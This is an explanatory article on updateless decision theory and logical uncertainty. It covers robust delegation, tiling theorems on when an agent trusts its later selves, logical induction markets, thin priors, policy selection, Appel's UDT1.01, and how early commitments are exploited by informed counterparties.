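Even making the agent ignorant of the right facts is difficult. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes a design that turned out to be updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations.

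### Garrabrant's argument about delegation

If the early agent can't write a policy, it can write a program that works out what to do. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant argued in 2017, in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, that this makes logical facts much harder to deal with than coin flips. For coin flips, the early agent hands control to a simple policy that it understands, but for logical facts it has to hand control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand.

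Garrabrant calls the general problem robust delegation. A limited agent designs a more powerful one and so starts out in control, but it can't easily keep that control. In most applications he has in mind, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI. Here they are the same agent at different times.

Garrabrant thinks that reflective stability requires a single centre of control for the agent's whole life. The centre has to be simple enough for the early agent to follow. The late agent has to keep following it, using all its extra ability to serve something that a much weaker agent could understand.

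This makes the problem hard, but not necessarily insoluble. Someone who can't compute the millionth digit of pi can still use a calculator, because she can state exactly what she wants from it. The early agent can't state so exactly what it wants from its later self. It can write down that the later self should use its mathematics for parity bets and disregard it when Omega asks for money. But an unforeseen offer might resemble either case, depending on whether the payoff in one situation depends on the agent's choice in another, and working that out may take mathematics that only the later self knows. The early agent would then have to let the later self decide whether the commitment applies, although the later self may gain by deciding that it doesn't.

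### When an agent has no wish to modify itself

Demski and his co-authors look for conditions under which an agent can trust its later selves. A "trustor" trusts a "trustee" if it wouldn't prefer to modify the trustee when given the chance. Whether it trusts the trustee therefore depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves and so has no motive to change those properties.

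In their model, some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond to particular observations in particular ways. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot might only pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

Their first theorem is that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. The theorem assumes Policy Fairness, which means that the value of a policy depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy with self-modifications, there is another that produces the same behaviour without them, so by Policy Fairness the two are worth the same.

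Policy Fairness would fail in Wei Dai's bargain if the staple agent could read the paperclip agent's program and cooperated only with agents that had rewired themselves. Even a UDT 1.1 agent would then have a reason to rewire itself.

Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that makes all its decisions in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They want a result that respects what they call the Vingean Principle, that the trustor may be unable to predict what the trustee will do. UDT 1.0 is a better candidate, because the agent makes each choice only when it faces it.

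The second theorem shows that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination. Under Policy Coordination, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. This assumption fails in the $10 or $20 game when q is 0.2. Taking $20 whatever the coin shows is the better policy, but after heads, taking $20 looks worse than taking $10. A UDT 1.0 agent in this game would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Demski and his co-authors concede that the theorem relies too heavily on Policy Coordination, which comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

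Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from five more detailed assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force further self-modifications.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modification is worth exactly what its harmless twin would be worth if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
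- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will choose.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response it would choose for another observation, considered separately, also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** If the agent knows only that its other response will be the best one, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew which response that was.

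To see how the proof works, suppose an action now would force the agent to pay Omega later. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that this action is worth no more than the best combination of a harmless action now and some response later. The other assumptions imply that the agent expects its later self to choose that response without being forced, so the agent gains nothing by binding itself.

The agent in this theorem trusts a choice that it can't predict, as the Vingean Principle requires. But Faith in Joint Argmax is very demanding. Demski and his co-authors compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit it almost violates the principle. An agent that hasn't yet done the relevant mathematics will often lack such knowledge.

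An appendix proves a fourth theorem, which keeps the first three assumptions and replaces the other two. It requires faith in only one choice at a time, but it also requires that learning one of the agent's responses never change which other response is best. The $10 or $20 game can satisfy Action Coordination if the agent is optimistic about its other self, but it always violates the second requirement, because learning that the other self takes $10 makes $10 the best choice. Demski and his co-authors prefer the third theorem.

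All four theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification. An agent that was indifferent might still modify itself.

### Whether the theorems cover logical learning

None of the four theorems covers an agent that learns new mathematics. They take the prior and the set of possible observations as given, but an agent still doing mathematics has neither in a usable form. *Understanding Trust* ends by using a variant of counterfactual mugging to describe what a theory for such an agent should achieve.

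In this variant, Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some trial flips before the one that counts. Suppose that on tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done after the same trial flips. UDT 1.1 then recommends paying only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After ten trial flips that all land heads, the chance is 11/12, so paying is worth

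1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10 ≈ −$0.83

and the agent refuses. But suppose that Omega bases the reward on how likely the agent is to pay, averaged over all the trial flips it might have seen. The agent should then pay whatever it saw.

The agent should therefore use the trial flips when deciding only if Omega uses them in its reasoning. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat calculations the same way, acting on a finished calculation unless doing so would lower what it gets in other cases. They conjecture that UDT 1.0 could do this with further conditions on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. They have not proved this, and they expect even the improved theorems to be "woefully unrealistic".

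Other work has not closed the gap. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with these theorems, Demski mentions a "limited tiling result" for agents that use logical induction but says this area still has the clearest open problems. *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes his 2025 sequel, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. In the sequel, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, whereas the earlier paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work.

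An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to go further. It begins with a plausible extension of the third theorem, that if Faith in Joint Argmax is off by at most ε, self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. It then argues that these errors average to zero over time for an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from its rewards. The note shows no sign of review, so its proofs need checking. Even if they are right, they don't settle the case of a single offer from Omega, because an agent can't learn from actual rewards what it would have received if a digit of pi had been different.

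### A contract, a program or a general rule

An agent that expects to learn mathematics therefore can't yet rely on a general rule for all its self-binding. It can still use a contract like Nesov's, with a penalty for refusing to pay, or write instructions into a successor program, as in Slepnev's argument.

| | Contract for one bargain | Successor program | General decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
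| What must the agent foresee? | The particular offer, and how a third party will recognise a breach | The kind of offer, and how to tell it from an ordinary bet | No particular offer, but its prior must give sensible weights to whatever turns up |
| What does it cost? | A fee for each contract | The work of writing it, plus losses when it binds a choice that should have stayed free | The losses from following a bad prior |
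| What must be true of the later self? | It would rather pay than suffer the penalty | It runs the program unaltered | It keeps following the rule as it learns more |
| Does it work for logical facts? | Yes, if the agent signs before it knows the answer | Yes, for offers the agent can describe | Nobody has shown how |

A contract requires the least understanding of the later self. In Nesov's example, the agent only has to know that its later self would rather lose $100 than $1,000. But the cost grows with the number of bargains. Suppose there are 1,000 offers like Omega's, each on a different digit, and the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting each one. Committing to pay in all of them is worth $4,950, but the contracts, at $5 each, would cost $5,000.

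If a program that recognises all 1,000 offers costs $200 to write, the agent comes out $4,750 ahead. But the program might also misclassify an even-money parity bet as one of Omega's offers and fix the agent's side in advance. Each time it does, the agent loses the $100 it could have won by calculating the digit, so 48 such errors would wipe out the gain.

A general rule such as UDT would also cover offers that nobody had thought of, but it needs a prior, which Demski calls "a real cost" in *Coherent Care* (2026). Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's present beliefs (and, for the causal theory, information about causes), whereas UDT also needs the beliefs the agent started with. He thinks one of the main open questions for supporters of UDT is what this prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should contain. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* adds that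 UDT works well when the prior gives the agent's situation a high probability, but that in some senses it "does not learn". If the prior gave the actual situation almost no weight, the agent will keep making sacrifices there for the sake of situations the prior favoured.

Garrabrant's difficulty hardly affects a contract about one digit. The early agent only has to understand the instruction "pay", which it can do however much smarter its later self becomes. The more kinds of offer an instruction covers, the more the early agent has to rely on its later self to judge which offers fall under it.

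## Building beliefs that do not absorb new mathematics

For bargains about logical facts, an updateless agent needs a prior that still gives weight to mathematical claims after the agent has refuted them. Since it can't list every claim in advance, it needs a way to work out, for each new question, how much weight it would have given each answer while ignorant. The leading theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved claims is the obvious starting point.

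### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities each day. A slow process feeds it theorems, and the algorithm's task is to predict them before they arrive.

The logical induction criterion treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the sentence's probability on that day. The traders are computer programs that look at the prices and place orders. They include every such program whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The prices satisfy the criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

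Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is 7" at 20 cents for all large n. If efficient programs can't predict these digits, about one in ten will be a 7. A trader that sells one share for each digit then collects 20 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. After a thousand digits it has made about $100, and it can continue forever. The criterion rules this out, so the price has to settle near 10 cents.

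The prices also have to be consistent across related claims, even before anyone has checked those claims. Suppose a program will print a single digit, and shares in "it will print 0" and "it will print 1" trade at 70 cents each. A trader that sells one share of each takes in $1.40 and will pay out at most $1, so it gains at least 40 cents without running the program.

The criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch Book test, because an agent only has to avoid being exploited by strategies that an efficient program could find.

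Garrabrant and his co-authors call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It wastes computing power and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor.

A more basic problem for an agent that wants a fixed prior is that the prices move. The price of "the digit is even" starts near 50 cents and ends near $1 or zero, and this shift sets the earlier self against the later one. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor (anything that satisfies the criterion) learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This trust helps when the agent is betting on parity, but when Omega asks for $100, the present beliefs are the ones that favour paying.

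### An inductor that receives no theorems

One idea is to give the inductor no theorems. *Universal Inductors* defines a universal inductor as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s that satisfies the criterion without them. To apply it to arithmetic, we assign a sentence to each position in the string and condition on the theorems of arithmetic. It then behaves like an ordinary logical inductor for arithmetic.

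This looks promising as a thin prior because the mathematics seems to enter only through the condition. An agent could drop the condition at any time to recover weights that do not reflect the mathematics.

Garrabrant's failed attempt at an updateless agent had two parts. One produced logical facts. The other used a universal inductor to choose a policy, which assigned an action to each set of facts the first part might produce. Garrabrant concluded that the design had several faults, one of them shared by all similar proposals: a powerful universal inductor has good beliefs about the late digits of pi even if nobody has told it that it is doing arithmetic.

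The reason is that strings with shorter descriptions get more weight. Each extra bit of program roughly halves a string's weight. A short program can print the digits of pi forever, but a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer program, which also has to specify where the departure comes. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, that string gets about a millionth of the weight of pi. An inductor that has seen enough early digits therefore assigns high probability to the rest of pi following.

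Conditioning on the binary digits of pi one after another has the same effect as announcing them to the market. If the market kept pricing each digit at 50 cents, a trader that calculates pi could start with one cent, stake everything on the right answer each time, and have over $10,000 after 20 digits. The price therefore can't stay at 50 cents.

Benson-Tilsen describes the traders as learning logical facts behind the scenes. They compute for longer to make better trades, and their trades build what they learn into the prices, and nobody can remove it afterwards. If a computation has finished and returned 0, the inductor can't give us a reasonable answer about what it would have believed if the computation had returned 1.

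A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's post agreed that this hidden learning was a serious problem, but thought it was more natural to study as a problem about belief, without the decision theory. Some traders might have goals of their own and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. An agent would then have reason to distrust the market even about what is true.

### Changing one digit inside the market

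In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Alex Appel works out what an agent with these beliefs would do when Omega's offer depends on a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent that would have paid $1 if it were 0. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for the $1. An agent that doesn't know the digit would commit to paying, which is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. But a universal inductor that has run for long enough, and has seen enough of pi, is almost certain of the digit. If the digit is 1, the agent adopts the policy of paying, which it expects to cost nothing. If the digit is 0, it refuses to pay. If Omega accepts the policy of paying as genuine, the agent wins $2 half the time and otherwise loses nothing, for an average of $1.

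One would expect Omega to reject it, because if the digit had been 0, the traders would have calculated a 0 and the agent would have refused. Appel answers that we can't say cleanly what the traders would have calculated. Some use well-known algorithms for pi, and others use algorithms nobody has invented yet. Some run their calculations in encrypted form or estimate the digits by random sampling. Others check their own work and return an error message if anyone tampers with it. To change the digit for all of them, Omega would have to change everything connected with it, and eventually all of mathematics.

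Suppose the true digit is 1 and Omega changes only the calculations it can recognise. Appel compares two inductors. In inductor A, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations Omega can't recognise. In inductor B, most of it belongs to traders whose calculations Omega can recognise. When Omega supposes that the digit is 0, A still believes it is 1 and would pay, while B believes it is 0 and would refuse. So Omega rewards A and not B, although they answer every question in the real world the same way. Appel calls this an unfair problem and concludes that what the agent would do if the digit were different depends on how it happened to be built.

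This objection is strong against any prior that has to determine what the agent would believe if pi were different, but weaker against an agent that only wants its earlier weights back. The inductor had definite prices on day 10, and the agent can recompute them on any later day, whatever the digit turns out to be, but those prices are not very good.

Appel also argues that an agent shouldn't want to be ignorant of everything. Suppose Omega plays the same game with a random bit, and the agent may first look at an auxiliary bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance and matches Omega's bit 75% of the time. Paying whatever the auxiliary bit shows is worth $0.50. But suppose the agent looks, refuses if the auxiliary bit is 0, and is a payer if it is 1. This is worth

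0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

so looking is worth 12.5 cents. As with the trial flips of the biased coin, this holds only if Omega keeps the auxiliary bit as it really was. Appel proves in general that an agent gains, or at least doesn't lose, by learning whatever the predictor holds fixed before it chooses a policy for the rest. The proof uses classical probability, so it doesn't quite carry over to logical induction. If something like it does carry over, the right amount of ignorance depends on the predictor as well as the agent, and no single prior could be thin enough for every bargain without being too thin for some.

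### Four requirements that conflict

Benson-Tilsen lists what a thin prior would have to do:

- **It absorbs no further logical facts.** When the agent computes the prior more precisely, without conditioning on anything, the prior must not start to penalise worlds for getting some piece of mathematics wrong.
- **It knows the consequences of policies.** Otherwise the agent can't use it to choose one.
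- **It can make use of later computations.** The world is complicated, and the agent will have to do mathematics to get by in it.
- **It is thin and not merely small.** A small prior is a finite belief state that the agent computes once and then uses to decide which computations to run next. Those computations decide what happens after that.

A small prior makes an agent stable in a trivial sense, since the agent never reconsiders its original decision. Benson-Tilsen objects that an outsider can say very little about such an agent, except that it does whatever looked best at one moment. He would accept a small prior if it contained enough knowledge for the agent to learn from later computations and if people understood it well.

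The simplest candidate he suggests for a thin prior is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, where each position records whether a particular sentence is true. We might allow only sequences that follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The agent would need to be able to compute the probability of any finite list of results, such as "this program returns 1 and that one returns 0", in reasonable time.

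The second candidate is a function that takes a finite list of results and returns a distribution, which represents the agent's best guess about a world where computations give those results. Conditioning a single distribution produces one such function, but there are others. In the example of the guessed coin, probabilities alone couldn't settle what would have happened if the guess had been different. A function can answer that question, which matters if Omega means to change the digit and leave the agent's program alone. Benson-Tilsen adds a third version, whose input also includes the agent's action.

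A very ignorant prior easily meets the first requirement. Suppose it gives every sentence a probability of 50%, independently of all the others. Thinking will never change these probabilities. But suppose the agent runs a program that computes a digit of pi, and the program prints "even". The prior treats the printout as unrelated to the digit, so it still puts "the digit is even" at 50%, and the agent can't use what it has learned.

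To fix this, we would have to build into the prior the connection between the program's output and the digit, and do the same for every program that a policy might run. Finding these connections is itself mathematics. An inductor finds them by letting its traders calculate, but the traders then also find the digit.

| Candidate | Does it leave new facts out? | Does it know the consequences of policies? | Can it make use of later computations? |
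|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence at 50%, independently | Yes | No | No |
| A universal inductor that keeps running | No | Increasingly well | Yes |
| An inductor stopped on an early day | Yes | Poorly | Only through the policy it chooses |

The third candidate is a small prior, so it fails the fourth requirement unless we can understand and trust what it will do. Benson-Tilsen says one might relax the first requirement and ask only for a prior updateless enough to keep the agent stable. He also concedes that a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgement about which impossible worlds are reasonable to consider, in which case we won't find it through mathematics alone.

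### Letting an early stage decide how to use a later one

Abram Demski took up the third candidate in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent has to act on day n. Instead of choosing an action by the prices of day n, it goes back to the prices of a much earlier day, f(n), and uses them to choose a policy. Here a policy is a program that takes the prices of day n as its input and returns an action. If E_f(n) is the expected utility by the early prices, the agent chooses

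π* = argmax over π of E_f(n)(u | the agent uses π)

and then runs π* on the prices of day n. The early stage decides what to do with the later stage's knowledge without having that knowledge itself.

As a simplified example, suppose that by day m the market has settled the parity of the first m digits of pi and gives every later digit a 50% chance of being odd. The agent acts on day 1,000,000, and f(n) is the square root of n, so the early stage is day 1,000. Omega checks the 50,000th digit. If it is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit.

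The early stage assigns "odd" a probability of 50%. The policy "pay, whatever the later prices are" is worth $4,950, and "pay only if the later prices favour odd" is again worth nothing, so the early stage chooses to pay. By day 1,000,000 the market prices have settled on "even", but the agent still pays.

If someone offers the agent an even-money bet on the parity of the same digit, the early stage instead chooses the policy of betting on whichever side has the higher price on day 1,000,000, and the agent wins its $100. The agent has correctly bound itself in the earlier case and left itself free in this one, without needing a separate contract for either.

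Now suppose Omega uses the 500th digit, which is also even. The market settled this on day 500, so the early stage already gives "odd" a probability of zero. Paying is therefore worth −$100, so the agent refuses. A commitment to pay was worth $4,950 under the market's day-400 probabilities, but the agent never consulted them.

| | 50,000th digit | 500th digit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "odd" on day 1,000 | 50% | 0% |
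| Value of always paying, by the prices of day 1,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Policy chosen | Pay | Refuse |

Demski's answer is to make f grow more slowly. If f(n) were the cube root of n, the early stage would be day 100, and it would pay on the 500th digit too. But the prices on day 100 are worse. By then the market may not have learned that later prices are more accurate than earlier ones. In that case the early stage would have no reason to use later prices for the parity bet, and would pick a side in advance. Demski regards this as a trade-off, because an agent that wants to bargain over easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He objects that policy selection gives no guidance on how to choose f.

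*Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of the proposal, recommends making decisions "at the earliest stage where they can be sensibly made", but admits that it isn't clear what "sensibly" should mean. Because an early market can't reason about every function from later prices to actions, the paper suggests making policies about a few key beliefs, such as the probability of one digit.

Demski limits the number of policies by adding new ones slowly. If the early stage had to compare a huge number of policies using only rough estimates of their values, the policy with the highest estimate would probably be overrated. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can make money by betting that the top policies will do worse than estimated, and these bets correct the estimates.

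In the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, a reader asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and settle each one as soon as it found it. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise a mugging or to decide sensibly how to respond. Another reader proposed a third stage, day f(f(n)), to choose how the agent should use day f(n). In the example, f(f(1,000,000)) is about day 32, so the agent would be protected against learning the 500th digit too soon but would depend on beliefs from the first month.

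### What a slower start cannot fix

Demski himself called policy selection "just a dirty trick", but said it solved more problems than any other trick he knew. Some of its failures are unrelated to f.

To learn what its policies lead to, the agent occasionally has to pick one more or less at random, which researchers call exploration. In a problem called Troll Bridge, the agent would like to cross a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses while exploring. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to disaster. It would then cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge, so the claim would be true. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, it can prove the claim. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to disaster and stays on its side, although it could have crossed safely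 at any time when it wasn't exploring. However slowly f grows, the early stage eventually finds this proof. (Demski had not checked the argument in detail.)

Demski was also dissatisfied with what policy selection shows about stability. An agent could choose one policy for a whole series of decisions, and that policy would probably not replace itself with another that ran about as fast. But the agent would be locked into that policy, and Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be stable. He didn't expect this approach to produce one.

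Demski's doubts had grown by 2019, when he argued in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that updateless decision theory may be wrong in spirit and not only in its details. The theory requires the agent not to update, but thinking for longer is a kind of updating, and an agent that hardly thinks gets bad results. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs. Nothing guarantees that an agent with poor early beliefs knows how poor they are either, and it would need to know at least that much to choose the policy of waiting and thinking more. Ideally, early beliefs would already reflect every possibility that later thinking might bring up. Demski mentions thin priors as one way to describe this ideal, and says that nobody has found anything like one.

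Demski's other criticism is about dealing with other agents. An agent that settles its policy first can force the rest to adapt, so each has a reason to choose its policy at an earlier stage. Policy selection leaves f open, and two such agents would compete to make it smaller. Each would have less time to think, yet would need a more complicated policy that allows for all the other's possible policies. If they need to cooperate, they have to predict each other. Demski argues that they can learn to do this only from experience, which an updateless agent refuses to use when it chooses its policy.

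He still thought it worthwhile to be updateless about coins and other physical facts, though not about mathematics, and was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently. He raised the possibility that agents might learn to be updateless. We would specify how an agent should learn, rather than fix its prior at the start, so that it comes to handle cases like counterfactual mugging correctly.

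### Asking an early self a late question

The theorems that Demski and colleagues published in 2025 start from a given prior instead of constructing one. In *UDT1.01*, Appel (posting as Diffractor, 2024) made a more direct attempt, aiming to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. Appel planned ten posts and promised the algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence's page lists only the first five.

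The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, considers which self an agent should consult. Appel rejects the self that would have existed if pi were different, because there is no fact about what it would have believed and it couldn't have bound the agent anyway. A very early self would usually prefer to delay committing until it knew more. The self that has just seen the result would say it is too late to care. For effects on other possible outcomes, Appel therefore settles on the latest self that didn't yet know which way things would go. The agent uses its present beliefs for the ordinary future effects of an action.

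For the 500th digit, the agent consults day 499, and for the 50,000th digit, day 49,999. The rule replaces Demski's single f with a different day for each question, which removes much of the trade-off, since the agent never uses worse beliefs than the bargain requires. The agent can also break its promise if the stakes now look much higher than its earlier self expected.

Appel also gives a version of the argument that learning is worthwhile for logical-inductor agents. Such an agent converges to thinking that it should put off decisions, but only under what Appel calls the "dubious assumption" that deciding on an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. The assumption fails if a simple-minded opponent can see the agent's present commitments but can't predict what its cleverer later self will do, or if the agent expects its later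 self to misjudge the consequences.

An agent can consult its early self about a sentence only if the early self had an opinion on it. On day n, an ordinary logical inductor has prices for a limited number of sentences, and the agent may later need a price for one that nobody had traded. The fifth post of *UDT1.01* proposes that the early self keep an algorithm instead of a list of prices, so that the algorithm can calculate an answer when the later self queries it.

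An early self that could calculate for as long as it liked would find the digit, so Appel lets its thinking time grow only in proportion to the length of the question. If it gets one second for each digit in the number giving the position, it has about 12 seconds to think about the trillionth digit of pi and about 15 for the quadrillionth. That is far too little time to calculate either, so it still assigns "odd" a probability of 50% and the agent pays Omega.

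The agent also uses this rule to decide when to refuse. If Omega's coin is whether 206,892,346 is even, the early self knows the answer almost as soon as it has read the number, so the agent keeps its money. It would also refuse if Omega spent months naming the billionth digit as "1 + 1 + 1 + ...", because the early self would have had time to calculate the digit by the time Omega finished. The rule therefore separates easy coins from hard ones without anyone having to choose f. A reader objected that difficulty is irrelevant, and that the agent should ask whether Omega had already done the calculation and whether Omega would really have paid. Those questions do affect the value of the bargain, but even an agent satisfied with both answers still needs a probability for the digit.

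Turning a logical inductor into such an algorithm is difficult because each trader's orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on the orders, so the market has to find prices that are consistent with all the orders at once. No computer can do this for infinitely many sentences. The market would also have to check infinitely many bets to find out whether a trader had overspent.

Appel solves both problems with a market arranged like a hotel with infinitely many floors. Sentences of length k live on floor k. Traders betting on a sentence may look only at prices from the same or lower floors and the same or earlier days. They collect their money on the ground floor and carry it upstairs, spending some and leaving some behind on the way. To find the day 1,000 price of a sentence of length 40, the agent needs to work out prices for at most 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 combinations of floor and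 day. Each combination involves finitely many sentences, so the calculation ends. The early self therefore has an opinion about every sentence, including those that nobody asked about until much later.

Appel lists three problems with this construction. Traders may not use the price of a long sentence to bet on a short one, so some errors go uncorrected. Statements about the agent's future expected utility are longer than those about its present expected utility, so if the early self is asked about some future situation and realises that things will go well there, traders can't use this to raise its overall estimate. Appel's argument that an agent would want to adopt UDT1.01 relied on this sort of trade.

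The second problem is that a trader can spend a fraction of a cent to push the price of "what you do in this situation matters a great deal to your earlier self" to an extreme, and can do so for a great many situations. An agent that trusted these prices might commit itself to terrible decisions. Appel thinks an auction could help, because traders would have to spend real money to claim that a situation was important, but has not worked out how to run one.

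The third problem concerns very long sentences. A trader that wants to keep all the floors in order must leave some money on each, so it has less to spend as it climbs. If it starts with $1 and leaves half its money on every floor, it reaches the 21st floor with less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. A more patient trader can save a single cent for that floor and set whatever prices it likes there. Appel believes that on day n the market can sensibly price sentences up to some multiple of n in length, and perhaps somewhat further. Beyond that, traders wait so long to get their money back that they are rarely available to correct prices.

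Appel accepts that early beliefs about extremely late questions will therefore be "total garbage", and proposes that the agent ignore its early selves on such questions and consult a later self instead. This works only if the early selves also believe that the agent's actions so far in the future hardly affect them. The second problem is that the market may lead them to believe the opposite. Appel had not managed to plug a logical inductor into UDT1.01, and encouraged others to try.

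## How a commitment made too early goes wrong

An agent that binds itself before doing the mathematics has to rely on the weights it has at that moment. Those weights can mislead it if the person making the offer already knows the digit, if another agent has committed first, if the agent has failed to think of some possibility, or if it has the mathematics wrong. Its later self will often notice the problem, but by then the commitment prevents it from acting on it.

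### Offers from someone who knows the digits

Suppose an agent has bound itself to pay $100 whenever someone offers Omega's terms on a digit that it considers equally likely to be odd or even. A swindler with a table of the digits of pi offers those terms only on even digits, so he always collects. The agent expects to gain $4,950 from each bargain but loses $100 every time, for a total loss of $100,000 over 1,000 bargains.

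Insurers call this adverse selection. Terms that would be sensible on average attract the people who know they will profit from them. The successor program in Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* has this weakness if its only instruction is to pay when asked.

A run of losses is evidence that the swindler is cheating, even though each digit on its own still looks like a fair bet to an agent that can't calculate it. If the choice of digits had nothing to do with their parity, the agent would win $10,000 about half the time, and the chance of losing ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

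The natural reply is that the agent's prior should have allowed for who makes the offer. Let s be the share of offers that come from swindlers. A commitment to pay is then worth

(1 − s) × $4,950 − s × $100

per offer, which is positive as long as s is below 98%. So when the terms are this generous, even strong suspicion makes no difference. If the reward were only $150, an honest offer would be worth $25, and the agent shouldn't commit if s is above 20%.

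However, s is a share of offers, and a swindler's offers cost him nothing. If a single swindler makes 1,000 offers for every honest one, the agent loses about $95 per offer on average, even on the generous terms.

An agent that keeps a record can limit the damage. Suppose it starts with a 1% suspicion that all its offers come from a swindler who picks only losing digits. After 13 straight losses, the suspicion has risen to nearly 99% and the agent should stop paying, having lost $1,300 instead of $100,000. An updateless agent could adopt this rule in advance, provided that an honest Omega judges each offer by what the agent would do given its actual record. But a contract that only requires payment doesn't include this rule. A more patient swindler could also get around the rule by letting the agent win once. If the agent has considered only swindlers who never pay, a single win convinces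 it that it is dealing with Omega. The swindler can then collect on the other 999 offers and finish $89,900 ahead.

The reply therefore requires the agent to know, before it binds itself, what kinds of people might approach it, what they can calculate, how they choose their digits and how often they will come. Some of these facts are themselves mathematical. For example, whether a stranger could have calculated the trillionth digit of pi depends on what algorithms exist, which the agent may not know.

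The value of even an honest offer depends on how the other party chose the question. A comment under *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* suggests that the agent should consider all the questions Omega might have asked. Benford's law implies that the first digit of an enormous power is even 39.11% of the time, compared with 50% for a digit of pi. An agent that thinks Omega is equally likely to ask either kind of question should assign a probability of about 44.6% to "even". Omega could remove some of the doubt by fixing its terms before it calculates the digit, but the agent would need a way to check that it had.

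### Deciding in ignorance what to learn from

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updatelessness about logical facts, argued in 2024 that the problem is more fundamental than swindlers. He said an agent can't have both the full benefit of learning and the full benefit of not responding to what it learns. He was answering the claim that highly capable AIs would avoid conflicts with one another simply by being updateless.

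Soto accepts that an agent can bind some choices and leave others free if it knows which offers it will face. In his example, an agent that expects a quiz host to ask for the trillionth digit of pi could commit to calculating the digit when asked and then forgetting it. But an agent usually doesn't know which situations it will face, how a given fact will matter in them, or even which facts it might learn.

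Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this conflict by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because the conflict recurs when it makes that decision. Suppose the agent calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and runs a procedure to decide whether to disregard it. If the procedure uses the digit, the agent will find that disregarding it costs $100 and will refuse to pay Omega. Omega can predict this, and will give such an agent nothing if the digit is odd. If the procedure doesn't use the digit, then the agent decided beforehand whether to disregard it, and that decision was only as good as what the agent knew at the time. Adding a procedure for choosing the procedure leads to the same two options.

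Many agents fall between the one that settles everything at the start and the one that responds to everything it learns. They respond to some kinds of facts and ignore others. Soto claims that no rule for choosing among them works for every prior. He doesn't offer a formal proof, and he allows that a particular agent might do very well in practice, because it may find that whole areas of knowledge are nearly always safe to explore.

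Soto compares an agent that freezes its prior, and so acts forever on its first beliefs, to a reckless gambler who stakes everything on every bet. If the gambler has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet, this strategy maximises his expected wealth, but his chance of surviving ten bets is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule stakes 20% of his money each time and never loses it all. Soto adds that the comparison may mislead, because agents that respond to everything they learn may lose their resources to others who exploit them.

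Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this was not updatelessness as he understood it. He said an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his argument was about whether an agent should let its actions depend on the information. An agent has to decide this using its prior, and agents with different priors may make conflicting decisions. Yudkowsky's description fits a single bargain with known odds, where the agent can learn the digit, pay Omega anyway and lose nothing by its past self's standards. His description is less reassuring when the past self had no sensible view of what to want.

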